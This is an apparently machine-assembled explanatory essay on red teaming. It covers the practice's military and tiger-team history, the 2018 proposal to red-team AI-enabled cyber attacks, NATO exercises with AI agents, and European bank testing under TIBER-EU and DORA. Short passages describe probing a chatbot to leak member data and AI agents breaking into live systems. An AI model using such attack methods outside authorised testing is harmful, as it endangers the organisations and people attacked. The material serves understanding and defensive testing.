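# Red teaming in security practice, and its use for AI-enabled cyber attack and defence

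## What red teaming is, and why it was proposed for AI-enabled attacks

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it. The team uses a real adversary's methods against the organisation's own computers, premises or staff, under written limits that rule out lasting damage. The aim is to learn how an attack would go before a real one happens, and then to fix whatever let the red team in. Armed forces have trained against people playing the enemy for two centuries, and government agencies have sent people to break into their own computers since the 1960s. In 2018 a group of AI researchers and security specialists proposed using red teams to study AI-enabled attacks, because nobody knew how much artificial intelligence would help people attack computer systems or defend them.

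A red team has two jobs under the official US definition, given in the *red team* glossary entry of NIST, the government's standards agency. It demonstrates what a successful attack would do to the organisation and, though this part is easy to forget, what works for the defenders.

The defenders are the blue team, made up of the staff who guard the systems and any software agents that work for them. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds a neutral referee, the white team, whose duties include enforcing the rules and scoring the sides, according to NIST's *White Team* entry. When a company tests itself in secret, scoring matters less, and the role goes to a control team, a few insiders who know that the intruders are authorised, set the limits and can stop the exercise. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a framework for such tests, in which the control team manages the test from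 inside the target, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page. The ECB called it the "white team" until 2025, when it changed the name to match a new EU law, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*, but both names are still in use.

### One credit union, three exercises

People use "penetration test", "red team test" and "purple team exercise" loosely, but an organisation learns quite different things from each. An invented credit union can serve as an example. It has 200 staff, a website where members apply for loans, and an internal database that moves members' money.

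The credit union starts with a penetration test. It hires testers for two weeks to examine its loan website and the server behind it, and tells its IT staff to expect them. The testers look for as many ways in as they can find and report eleven weaknesses, including an administrator page that still accepts the default password. The IT staff fix all eleven. The credit union has learned a lot about its website, but not whether its staff would notice a real intruder, because they were expecting the testers.

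A year later the director commissions a red team test and tells only three colleagues, who form the control team with her. The red team may take any route to the payments database that a criminal gang would take, but must stop before any money moves. Its members ignore the website and send a loan officer a fake application. When she opens the attachment, they gain access to her computer, where they find a stored password. They then cross to a file server and reach the database on day nineteen. The blue team, who don't know this is a test, see one odd login on day twelve and close the ticket. The red team's report lists only three weaknesses, but it also includes a timeline that marks the point at which the defenders could have stopped the attack.

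Then both teams sit in one room for a purple team exercise and replay the attack openly. A red team member says she is about to copy the stored password, then copies it. The analyst next to her sees nothing on his screen. They switch on a missing log, write an alert and repeat the step until the alert fires, then move to the next step. Because the blue team knows what is coming, the exercise can't show how it handles an unexpected intruder, but the defenders leave with working alerts.

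Rick Howard, a security writer and former commander of the US Army's computer emergency response team, distinguishes penetration testing from red teaming by method. In Howard (2020), *First principles*, penetration testers may pursue any flaw they find, while red teamers copy a known attacker. Howard's example is the criminal group Cobalt Spider, which MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' techniques, credited with 31 techniques and five software tools. A red team playing Cobalt Spider may use only those. Much actual practice is less strict. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, describes red teams that are free to discover counters no adversary has yet used. This looser version suits AI better, because a red team restricted to techniques criminals have already used would miss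 the attacks that AI has newly made possible.

Howard also calls any exercise in which a blue team responds to a red team "purple". The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* uses the word only for collaborative work between the two teams. This narrower sense is more useful because it separates secret tests from open replays, which produce different information.

### From war games to tiger teams

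The red and blue of red teaming come from the Prussian army. In 1811 Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian official, built a table model of real terrain, with blocks for military units. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who worked out casualties from tables and dice rolls and told each player only what he would have known in the field. As Caffrey (2000) recounts in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, the army later adopted a map version to train its officers. Blue blocks stood for the Prussians, who mostly wore blue, and red blocks for the enemy. For Caffrey, a thinking opponent is what typically separates a wargame from other exercises. A unit rehearsing a deployment, for example, is in a wargame only when someone on the other side is trying to disrupt it.

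Time-sharing exposed computers to thinking opponents in the 1960s. Earlier machines ran one person's job at a time, but a time-sharing machine served many people at once from separate terminals, so it had to keep each user out of the others' data. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that by 1967 the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, had carried out some penetration studies of these systems for the government. Groups known as tiger teams came to do such tests regularly. In October 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that tiger teams had succeeded every time they tried to get round the controls of an existing system.

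Roger Schell, the officer who commissioned that panel, took part in several of the break-ins and described them in Schell (1979), *Computer Security*. The team would log in as a legitimate user with access to a small part of the system and try to reach the rest. Each time it found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held confidential procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. A Pentagon system called GCOS copied part of its password list into main memory to check each login and left the copy there, where a user could print it without leaving a trace.

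Multics, which had a better security design than any other system Schell met, took more ingenuity to break into. It checked whether a user's request was permitted before carrying it out, but the team found that a user could change the request between those two steps. Once in, the team planted a trap door in the manufacturer's master copy. The trap door took up fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000 and let anyone with the right password skip the security checks. The manufacturer could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and shipped it to every Multics site. The manufacturer, Honeywell, later corrected all the flaws the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

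Schell was arguing for money for a new kind of secure operating system and used only examples from Schell's own break-ins, so the unbroken run of successes describes one group's targets. Still, two of Schell's conclusions bear on AI. The first is that the absence of a known break-in does not demonstrate security. The second is that a hostile power would need only normally competent computer professionals, though this was the impression of an expert who had done the breaking in. Tiger teams repeatedly showed that systems could be broken into, but they did not measure who could do it.

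### The 2018 proposal

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wanted to close that gap in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Their main worry about computer attacks was that AI could remove the trade-off between scale and quality. Attackers have had to choose between sending a million crude scam emails and sending a few messages, each researched and written for one victim (spear phishing). If AI does the research and writing, more people can mount effective attacks, more often and against more targets.

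Each part of that prediction is a claim about cost and skill, and the paper's appendix on further research acknowledged that many of the concerns about cyber attacks were hypothetical. The paper suggested red team exercises to replace speculation with observation. These would resemble the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between hacking machines, but would cover more kinds of attack, including social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. The organisers would learn how much skill particular attacks and defences require, and how well they work in practice.

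As of late 2026, AI agents (language models that run tools and commands in a loop to pursue a goal) have broken into a real company's live systems without a person directing each step. AI also finds flaws in software that organisations depend on, and those organisations are hurrying to patch them.

The model for the proposal was a contest that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, launched in 2014. In the 2015 qualifying round, 28 teams faced 131 programs over 24 hours and between them found flaws in 99. In the final, on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, seven machines played a hacking game against one another for eleven hours with no human help. Each machine received unfamiliar programs and had to find their flaws, produce working exploits as proof, and patch its own copies without slowing them down, while deciding how to divide its effort and react to its rivals. Every exploit and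 patch went to a central referee system, which scored all the players in the same way. A machine named Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the final and $2 million, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference that week.

Several features of the contest are worth copying: attack and defence met in the same game, the scoring was uniform, and a patch that crippled the program lost its owner points. But because no people played, the contest couldn't measure the skill a person needs, which was half of what Brundage and colleagues wanted to know. Its programs were also artificial, with a simplified connection to the outside world and no users, such as a loan officer who might open an attachment. Brundage and colleagues asked for attacks beyond the contest's memory flaws, which are errors that let an attacker corrupt a program's working memory. This wider range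 makes scoring much harder, because a referee system can run an exploit to see whether it works, but testing a fake loan application requires sending it to a person.

### What the proposal left open

Brundage and colleagues devoted a few paragraphs to the idea and followed them with a list of questions. Four of them decide whether a programme of this kind is worth its cost:

- Coverage. Can red teams find most of the serious weaknesses, or is there too much to attack? The Multics trap door is a discouraging precedent, since its hunters knew what they were looking for.
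- Responsibility and money. Who should run the exercises, and what would induce them to? The credit union pays for a test because it gets a list of its own weaknesses. A finding about how much AI helps novice attackers in general benefits everybody, so no single firm has much reason to buy it. DARPA met the same difficulty with public prize money.
- Uptake. What makes an organisation act on the lessons? The Defense Science Board found that red teams too far from the people who take decisions end up on the margins, and its chairman called the record of red teams in the US defence department "mixed at best".
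- Sharing. How can one organisation warn others that are open to the same attack without instructing the attackers? Elsewhere in the same appendix, Brundage and colleagues point to a habit of security researchers, who often publish a demonstration that a flaw exists and hold back the finished exploit.

They also asked what can be learned from the history of red teaming, what skills a person needs to undermine an AI system, and whether the method would also work for physical attacks and political manipulation.

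### The other meaning of red teaming

The question about undermining AI systems belongs to a different practice, which has since taken over much of the vocabulary of red teaming. Brundage and colleagues named two areas that seemed ripe for red teams: AI-enabled cyber attack and defence, where the red or blue team uses AI as a tool, and adversarial machine learning, where the AI system is the target. "AI red teaming" today mostly means a practice descended from the second, in which people probe a model, usually a chatbot, to make it produce harmful or faulty outputs. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anybody in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

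Suppose the credit union adds a chatbot to its website. An AI red team would try to get the bot to give illegal lending advice or reveal another member's balance. A red team of the kind proposed for AI-enabled attacks would use its own language model to write the fake loan application, find the stored password and plan the route to the database. The two kinds of red teaming overlap when an intruder takes over the credit union's bot and uses it as a way in.

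Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has become narrower than the practice it came from. In their account, red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenges the assumptions of a plan before anyone carries it out. They say AI companies now test finished models for individual flaws and neglect the users, software and institutions around them. They want red teams to work on a system from when it is first proposed until it is retired, and they warn that red teaming is only for show without a process for fixing what it finds.

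Their history is slightly oversimplified. The Defense Science Board did count devil's advocates and independent critics as red teams, which supports their account. But the tiger teams of the 1970s were narrow, technical and hostile, they attacked existing systems, and they were extremely useful. The complaint about scope is better supported, and it also applies to AI-enabled attacks. A researcher who asks a model to write an exploit and checks whether it runs has tested the model. Only an exercise with all of the parts in place can show whether a person with that model could get from the loan officer's inbox to the payments database while a blue team tries to stop them.

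## How military exercises set red against blue

To find out whether an attacker could get through, an exercise needs an enemy, a defender, referees and a way of keeping score. The US Army has run such exercises for decades at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. A visiting brigade of several thousand soldiers fights an enemy force based there for up to two weeks, mostly with lasers instead of ammunition. Many of the rules in the centre's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2018) solve problems that cyber exercises also have.

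### Inside the National Training Center

The military calls the red side the opposing force. At Fort Irwin this is the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which lives on the base. *Unique, Uncommon, Unrepeatable* (Anwar, 2017) reports that the regiment fights every brigade that comes for training. A unit training at home usually has to borrow its enemy from a neighbouring unit with the same uniforms and tanks. The resident regiment, by contrast, looks like an enemy, knows the ground, and has already seen the mistakes that most brigades make.

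The opposing force's freedom is limited, though. Major General Dean Cash, a former commander of the centre, explained the arrangement at a press briefing, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Ordinary soldiers in the opposing force can act as they like. Their commander can think freely but is "a condition set", meaning he must give the brigade the problem the trainers want it to practise.

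The exercise control group decides what that problem is. At Fort Irwin, a headquarters called the 52nd Infantry Division does this job while also playing the brigade's superior, so the controllers can steer the battle with ordinary orders without the brigade having to step outside the fiction. They also limit what the brigade knows. The division's intelligence staff first receive the brigade's simulated intercepts of enemy radio traffic, and may withhold them, alter them or pass them on, depending on the scenario. When the brigade attacks, it receives at most a 75 percent picture of the enemy's positions and obstacles. In larger exercises, the controllers plan such interventions in advance in a master scenario events list, a timetable of incidents to inject, such as a terrorist attack or a hostile news report.

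Every company in the field has at least one umpire, whom the Army calls an observer-coach/trainer. The umpire rules on who has shot whom and helps the unit improve. Candidates take a four-day course, ride along with a certified observer, score at least 70 percent on a live-fire test and lead two reviews while an assessor watches. Observers then travel with the unit and report what they see to an analysis centre.

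The exercise uses lasers for most of the scoring. Soldiers and vehicles carry sensors that register hits, and anyone whose equipment fails has to leave the battle until it works. Observers settle cases that the lasers can't, and they can impose a "penalty kill" on someone who breaks the rules. Casualties later rejoin through a procedure called reconstitution, so soldiers killed early in the desert exercise can continue training.

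The unit learns from the after-action review. The controllers suspend the battle, and the people who fought go over what happened. Riel (2016) photographed an artillery battery's review in *Observer Controller conducts After Action Review*. A platoon leader who is sure he was never seen can check the analysis centre's records for when the enemy's lasers hit him. Most visitors have to watch a review from an overflow tent or another building.

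Mock battles at Fort Irwin have many artificial limits. The opposing force may not capture the contractors who bring supplies, the contractors' convoys run at fixed hours, and dry lakebeds are off-limits to everyone. These limits do little harm to a brigade that has come to practise, but they matter much more when somebody wants to use the result as evidence, as the US military found in its Millennium Challenge exercise in the summer of 2002.

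### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost about $250 million. It involved 13,500 people and combined real troops, ships and aircraft with 42 linked computer simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the country had conducted. The command wanted to assess a new way of fighting, "rapid decisive operations", which relied on an intelligence process called operational net assessment. This process was meant to let a commander understand the enemy as a whole system and predict how it would react. The scenario, set in 2007, pitted a US-led blue force against a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Gulf.

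Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue and described his side of the exercise in a secret report, Van Riper (2002), *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. Technicians had cut his computer off from blue data, so he learned about the outside world from a fictional news channel and briefings by his own staff. He assumed that blue could hear anything he transmitted, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his control towers could signal to aircraft with lights. Before play started, the control group refused to let him mine the Gulf and fire on US ships from unmarked merchant vessels while blue was still arriving, because it did not want to rewrite blue's opening orders.

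Blue then gave Van Riper's general an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper had twice tried to open talks without success. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land, with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and saw no reaction from blue. Blue's analysts had noticed earlier that his forces were practising simultaneous strikes on a large US ship, but they classed the flights as training. When a second group of blue amphibious ships came through the straits early on 27 July, Van Riper concluded that war was coming anyway and struck first, from the air, from the sea and with missiles. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, says the simulated battle group sank in ten minutes.

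The dispute centres on the umpiring that followed. A retired naval officer with 30 years' surface warfare experience reviewed the simulated hits and found that blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group ruled that blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the controllers had worked backwards from the smallest fleet that blue needed to continue.

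On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions for the red forces to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. One instruction was for red crews to turn on their air-defence radars and absorb the expected blue strikes. If the strikes failed to clear the way, the controllers would switch the defences off. When blue couldn't gather enough troops to take four defended islands, the controllers made the garrisons on two of them surrender. Blue also couldn't find the red general, so the controllers supplied his location every day from 5 August until a blue raid killed him on the 9th, as scheduled. Van Riper wrote that blue was no longer facing an enemy who "could win", and that the event could be presented only as a training exercise.

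General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, agreed that the fleet had been sunk and refloated, but in the U.S. Department of Defense transcript he defended the controls on practical grounds. The transport planes were available for only 36 hours. If Van Riper had been allowed to spread a lasting chemical agent over the landing zone, real commanders would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the exercise could do neither. Kernan blamed the sinking partly on the simulation. The real ships had to keep to approved lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated copies there too, well within red's reach. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The ships' simulated defences had also started attacking civilian traffic, so the operators had switched some of them off.

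General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a more general defence of Millennium Challenge in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 20/8* (2002), saying he did not think it was rigged. He said that an experiment changes one thing at a time to see its effect, while an exercise sets one mind against another. Because Millennium Challenge was doing both, he said, "something has to give occasionally".

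The two sides mostly agree about what happened, but their arguments concern different conclusions. Kernan's points make the sinking a weaker forecast of how real ships would fare. When the naval officer recalculated the losses without hits from air-launched missiles, which the simulated defences could not stop, only one of the sunken ships, the cruiser *Antietam*, survived. But the recalculation still had the ships close to shore.

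Blue's failure to see the attack coming is harder to blame on software. Cash, who could watch both sides, told reporters that he had known about the strike in advance and wondered why blue's staff had not. Operational net assessment was supposed to tell them, and he said it had "obviously" failed, although the blue commander had sensed something from talking to other commanders. This was a real finding about one of the ideas under test, made while red could still surprise blue.

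The aircraft timetable alone doesn't excuse the later scripting. The new methods were supposed to help blue find the enemy's commander and work out where to attack, but the controllers did some of that work for blue, so any success that resulted is no evidence for the methods. In fairness to Joint Forces Command, Kernan did not claim that everything had worked. He was willing to put forward two of the four main concepts, and he said that the tools for net assessment were not ready yet.

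### Training and testing

A reset is reasonable in training. A headquarters that loses its fleet in the first week still has thousands of people waiting to practise, and they will learn more with a revived fleet than by sitting idle. In a test, the loss is itself a result, so the controllers can revive the fleet only if they first record what sank it and then exclude any later results that depend on the revival.

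Kernan and Pace associated free play with exercises and tight control with experiments, while Van Riper thought the concepts needed a free opponent because they were being tested. Each approach suits a different question. To learn whether a new tool speeds up planning, testers should keep the enemy's moves the same in runs with and without it, so that the tool is the only difference. Testing whether a force with that tool can beat an adaptive enemy requires letting the enemy adapt. For AI-enabled attacks, the first kind of study would be a fixed set of break-ins attempted with and without AI, and the second would be a live contest against a blue team.

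The US Defense Department also needs both kinds of evidence about its computers. Its cyber red teams attack its own networks and weapons. The National Security Agency certifies these teams and US Cyber Command accredits them. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), relies on them when it assesses a new weapon. If a red team takes over the weapon's computer, that is evidence about whether the weapon is ready. The office also studies red team attacks on military commands during exercises, where testing can again conflict with training. The testers learn a lot from an attack that shuts down the headquarters' network, but the attack can also end the training for everyone who uses that network.

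### Exercises on a cyber range

Most cyber exercises avoid that problem by using a cyber range, an isolated simulated network where an attacker can destroy systems without harming anyone. Crabtree and Orr (2019), in *Cyber Red/Blue and Gamified Military Cyberspace Operations*, compared the options for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. In their survey, tabletop exercises, where people talk through an attack, are good practice for making decisions but produce no measurements. Hacking competitions are cheap and technical, and they focus on individual computers. Ranges can be larger but cost more. Live exercises driven by a list of scripted events are the most realistic for both technology and decisions, but they are also the most complex and among the most expensive to run.

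Crabtree and Orr built a smaller alternative, in which people defend a simulated company against an automated attacker. The attacker follows a set sequence of steps but reacts to what the players do, and the software records the time of every alert and response. Analysts in the white cell, another name for the white team, watch the play and add their own observations. The game lacks a human enemy, but it provides exact timings and can be run often.

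NATO's range exercises still use people to play the enemy. The alliance-accredited Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn organises one of them, Locked Shields, every year. Blue teams defend copies of the same fictional country's networks against a red team. The blue teams earn points for keeping services running, stopping attacks, reporting incidents, and handling legal and media questions. Because they all defend the same systems, the organisers can rank them.

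NATO's Allied Command Transformation leads Cyber Coalition, whose 2026 edition ran from 27 November to 4 December and involved 29 NATO members and five partner states. About 1,800 people took part, according to the Irish Times (2026) and UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance's history in Estonia* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*. Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026) gives a lower number in its title, but it reports almost 1,300 for 2025 as well, so 1,800 is probably right. About 200 people ran the exercise from a range in Tallinn, and most of the others connected from home.

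This time the teams defended digital versions of their own countries instead of the imaginary ally of earlier editions. Planners wrote broad storylines, and each country fitted them to its own infrastructure. Ireland brought together more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks, including 18 from its electricity company, to stop a NATO red team from stealing classified data, shutting down the power grid and interfering with satellite signals. The organisers added alarming headlines and false reports. Fakti.bg describes another storyline in which teams investigated a hacked anti-drone system. NATO's own security centre had written the malware for the exercise.

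A map showed which countries' power grids the attackers had brought down. Sandra Murphy, a regimental sergeant major on the Irish side, said one of Ireland's two teams lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes and the other never lost it. Outage time is a useful measure and easy to understand, but each country had adapted the problem to its own systems, so outage times cannot be used to tell which country has the better defenders.

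In a smaller exercise on the same Tallinn range in May 2026, Estonian soldiers attacked simulated power and rail networks and US soldiers defended them, as DVIDS's *Sword 26* (2026) reports. The organisers kept the sides apart by putting the defenders in one place and scattering the attackers around the city. An officer from the Maryland Air National Guard pointed out in EIN Presswire's *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise* (2026) that real attackers don't sit beside the defenders and explain their plan. The exercise was still training, because the organisers controlled the objectives and outcomes, but the defenders had to find the intruders themselves.

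### AI agents at Crossed Swords

Alan Sewell, a lead planner of Cyber Coalition, told The Irish Times that the exercise did not use AI in 2026. The paper reported that security and ethical concerns had made the planners cautious. In the same week, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, warned that AI could cut the time between an attacker finding a flaw and using it from years to hours or minutes. The defenders practised against people working at human speed, so the exercise could not show how they would cope with the faster attacks he described.

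Crossed Swords, another exercise run by the Tallinn centre, trains people to attack as well as defend. The 2025 edition had 240 participants and two rival cyber headquarters, each representing a fictional country, according to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025). Some participants used AI tools that year. In DVIDS's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2026), an officer from the Maryland Air National Guard praised the "tactical AI-assisted execution", though he didn't say what the tools had done.

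*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisers made AI agents part of the training. In a new stream, participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives approved security organisations access to advanced models. Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) adds that the participants worked beside the agents as operators, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. The published accounts do not specify which actions an agent could take without a person's approval, or whether agents faced a blue team trying to stop them.

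No results from the stream appear to have been published by early December. The participants evaluated their agents, so they presumably know how often the agents succeeded and how often a person had to step in. Those figures would be useful, especially alongside the results of teams that attempted the same operations without agents. The only number OpenAI released covers its work with NATO as a whole. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026) reports that the alliance used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a month. As Sky TG24 pointed out, this measures how much the models processed and does not directly show how well they defended anything.

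## How a red team test of a live organisation is run

To learn how a particular organisation would fare against an attack, a red team has to attack it while its staff go about their normal work. A cyber range lacks the employees who open attachments, the forgotten servers and the managers who keep putting off repairs. Some of the most detailed public rules for live tests come from European financial regulators, who require large banks to undergo them.

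### Who has to undergo a test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, governs how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks. Firms that their regulators select must undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, though the regulator can change the interval. Despite the name, the credit union's penetration test would not qualify, because DORA calls for a covert red team test of live systems, built on intelligence about the attackers most likely to target that firm.

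The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets out the binding details. The firms it lists for testing are banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, the largest exchanges and insurers, and the institutions that settle and guarantee securities trades. Regulators can exempt a listed firm if its size or risks don't justify a test, and they can add others.

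The credit union would be far too small for the legal requirement to apply, but it could follow the same method voluntarily by using the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The framework was first published in 2018, and the Commission modelled its regulation on it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (November 2025), written for the large banks the ECB oversees, explains how the two fit together. The law sets out "what" a bank must do, and TIBER-EU explains "how" to do it. Only the law is binding, and it prevails where the two differ.

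### Preparing the test

The regulator starts a test by writing to a single contact person at the bank. It also appoints a test manager, who follows the test to the end and approves the main documents.

The bank first decides who will know about the test. It appoints a control team lead, who assembles a control team that the test manager must accept. The Commission wants the team to be as small as possible because each extra member makes a leak more likely. Defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual, so a leak would make the bank's defences look better than they are. Members also need to be senior. If the blue team detects the intruders, it will report them up the chain as it would real criminals, and someone near the top has to stop the report before it leaves the bank. Without such a person on the control team, the report may reach the police.

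The control team then decides what the red team should try to reach. It lists the bank's critical or important functions, meaning those, such as payments, whose disruption would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. It also lists the computer systems behind each function. The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions, and the bank's board must approve the list within six months of the regulator's letter.

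A bank may be tempted to leave out an old system that it knows is weak. It has to explain every critical function that it omits, so the test manager may notice an unconvincing reason. If not, the mistake becomes clear at the end, when the report is reassuring but the bank's security staff are still worried about that system. Tests also commonly leave out suppliers' systems. If a bank rents its payment software and the contract doesn't allow testing, the red team must stop at a boundary that a criminal would ignore. The ECB recommends including permission to test in these contracts.

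The list limits the targets, but the red team may reach them by any route through the bank's own systems. For each target system, the control team sets at least one flag, an objective that represents real harm. The harm can be to confidentiality (stealing data), integrity (altering it) or availability (making a service unusable). For a payments system, a good flag might be to change the amount on a dummy transfer. Gaining administrator rights would be a poor flag, because the red team could do it without showing whether members' money was at risk.

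Next the bank hires two suppliers. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how, and a red team carries out the attack. The red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references. Large banks supervised by the ECB must hire an external red team. Other firms may use their own staff if the regulator agrees, but must bring in an external team for every third test. In-house testers know which alarms the bank has and can avoid them in ways an outsider could not, so their attack may be unrealistically easy. An inexperienced team is more dangerous, because it may crash a system that customers are using.

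### From intelligence to scenarios

The threat intelligence provider spends about a month looking at the bank from outside. It searches for staff passwords for sale, web addresses that resemble the bank's, outdated software visible from the internet, and social media posts in which employees reveal how the bank works. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack, including their motives and usual methods.

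Real attackers can spend months on this research and can break the law, so the ECB advises the bank to narrow the gap by giving the provider an overview of the systems in scope and examples of recent attacks. The bank decides how much to share. If it is too cautious, the provider's report will cover only threats to banks in general.

The provider then proposes a range of attack scenarios, and the control team lead selects at least three. Together they must threaten the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the bank's systems or data, and they should involve different attackers and methods. Three scenarios that all begin with a phishing email would be a poor choice, because one good email filter could stop them all. The ECB's *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) recommends that, once the scenarios are settled, the bank and the provider check that the flags still make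 sense.

The written rules don't quite agree on how much the scenarios must cover. *What's new for TIBER-EU?*, by NVISO, a company that supplies red teams, points out that the Commission's regulation requires scenarios to target every function in scope, while the ECB's guidance does not. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the regulation's sentence is about the scenarios that the provider *proposes*, and the control team can pick three from a longer list that covers every function. Under either document, a function can be in scope without being attacked.

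One of the three scenarios may be an attack that no known group has carried out, which the ECB calls "scenario-X". This lets a bank test new AI-enabled attacks under the existing rules. It could test, for example, how its defenders cope with dozens of AI agents probing different systems at once, even if the intelligence provider has never seen a criminal group do this. If a known group already uses AI, the red team can imitate that group in an ordinary scenario.

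### Twelve weeks of attack

The red team spends two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a plan that covers the expected route to each flag, a schedule, and the methods that the rules of engagement forbid. The control team and the test manager have to approve the plan. The attack lasts at least twelve weeks, a minimum the Commission based on experience with earlier TIBER-EU tests.

Each scenario has three stages: getting into the bank's systems, moving through them, and carrying out the harmful act and getting out. The testers can run the scenarios at the same time or one after another, and can improvise when a route is blocked. They report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week.

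Paying a specialist team for twelve weeks is expensive, but a shorter test is less realistic. Testers in a hurry scan more machines and try more passwords each day, which makes them easier to notice than a patient criminal. A bank that cut the attack to three weeks might therefore overestimate how well its monitoring would detect a real attacker.

Even with twelve weeks, the red team often gets stuck. If nobody at the bank has opened a malicious attachment after a month, the control team can offer a leg-up, which is access or information that lets the testers continue. It might lend them an ordinary employee's laptop and login, so they can carry on as if one of their emails had worked.

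The ECB justifies leg-ups, the help the control team gives the testers, on the grounds that a skilled attacker with more time and no scruples would eventually have got the same thing. For that reason the control team may not hand over a flag or switch off a security control. Under the ECB's *Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the plan sets out likely leg-ups in advance, with deadlines. If help comes too late, the testers spend most of the twelve weeks trying to get in and the inner defences go untested, but if it comes too early, the test doesn't show whether the outer defences would have held.

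The testers must also log every leg-up, so that the report doesn't make an assisted attack look like a complete break-in. For example, they might report that the email defences held for four weeks, and that the red team was then given access to an employee's laptop and got from there to the payments system in nine days.

If an employee clearly detects the red team, the control team must propose a way to continue in secret, and the test manager must approve it. For instance, the control team could tell the analyst who detected the testers about the test, ask them to keep it secret, and have the testers resume from another machine. As a last resort, the red and blue teams can finish a scenario together. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the testers continue until the defenders detect them and then resume. This joint work counts towards the twelve weeks. If the control team turns to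 it too soon, the bank gets useful training but hardly any evidence of what its defenders notice on their own.

The control team, the two suppliers and the test manager agree on when to finish, unless danger to a live system forces an early halt. If the red team captures the last flag without being detected, it has learned a lot about detection but nothing about response, so there is a case for continuing the test. The team can use the remaining weeks to act more and more conspicuously until somebody reacts.

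The control team lead then tells the blue team that the intruders were testers. Both sides write reports and replay the attack together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced that a purple team exercise had also become compulsory.

If the bank followed the rules, the regulator gives it an attestation, a certificate that it ran the test properly. The test has no pass or fail result, so a bank can get the attestation even if its defences failed. The regulator may refuse to give one to a bank that repelled every attack if somebody tipped off the blue team.

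### CBEST, the British version

The Bank of England started a similar programme, CBEST, in 2014, four years before the ECB published TIBER-EU. The Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes much the same stages, with a "control group" doing the control team's job. UK regulators agree on a list of firms to test rather than testing at a fixed interval. They can also request a test after a real incident, and firms can volunteer. Both suppliers must be independent companies with CBEST accreditation, so firms cannot use in-house teams. The testers also assess how well the firm detects and responds to attacks. A CBEST takes 9 to 12 months on average, with about 14 weeks for penetration testing. A European test that used all the time allowed at every stage would take more than a year. The Bank also publishes common findings from its tests without naming the firms.

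### A published case

Banks keep their test reports confidential because attackers could use them to plan a break-in. The best public accounts of live tests come from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which runs test attacks on organisations at their request and sometimes publishes an anonymised account. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A) describes a three-month test of a critical infrastructure organisation. A few insiders, whom CISA calls trusted agents, acted as a control team.

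The red team began with no inside knowledge. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees, and one of them ran two malicious files. A security control that the testers hadn't known about stopped the files from giving them access. The organisation's security software raised an alert, which nobody read.

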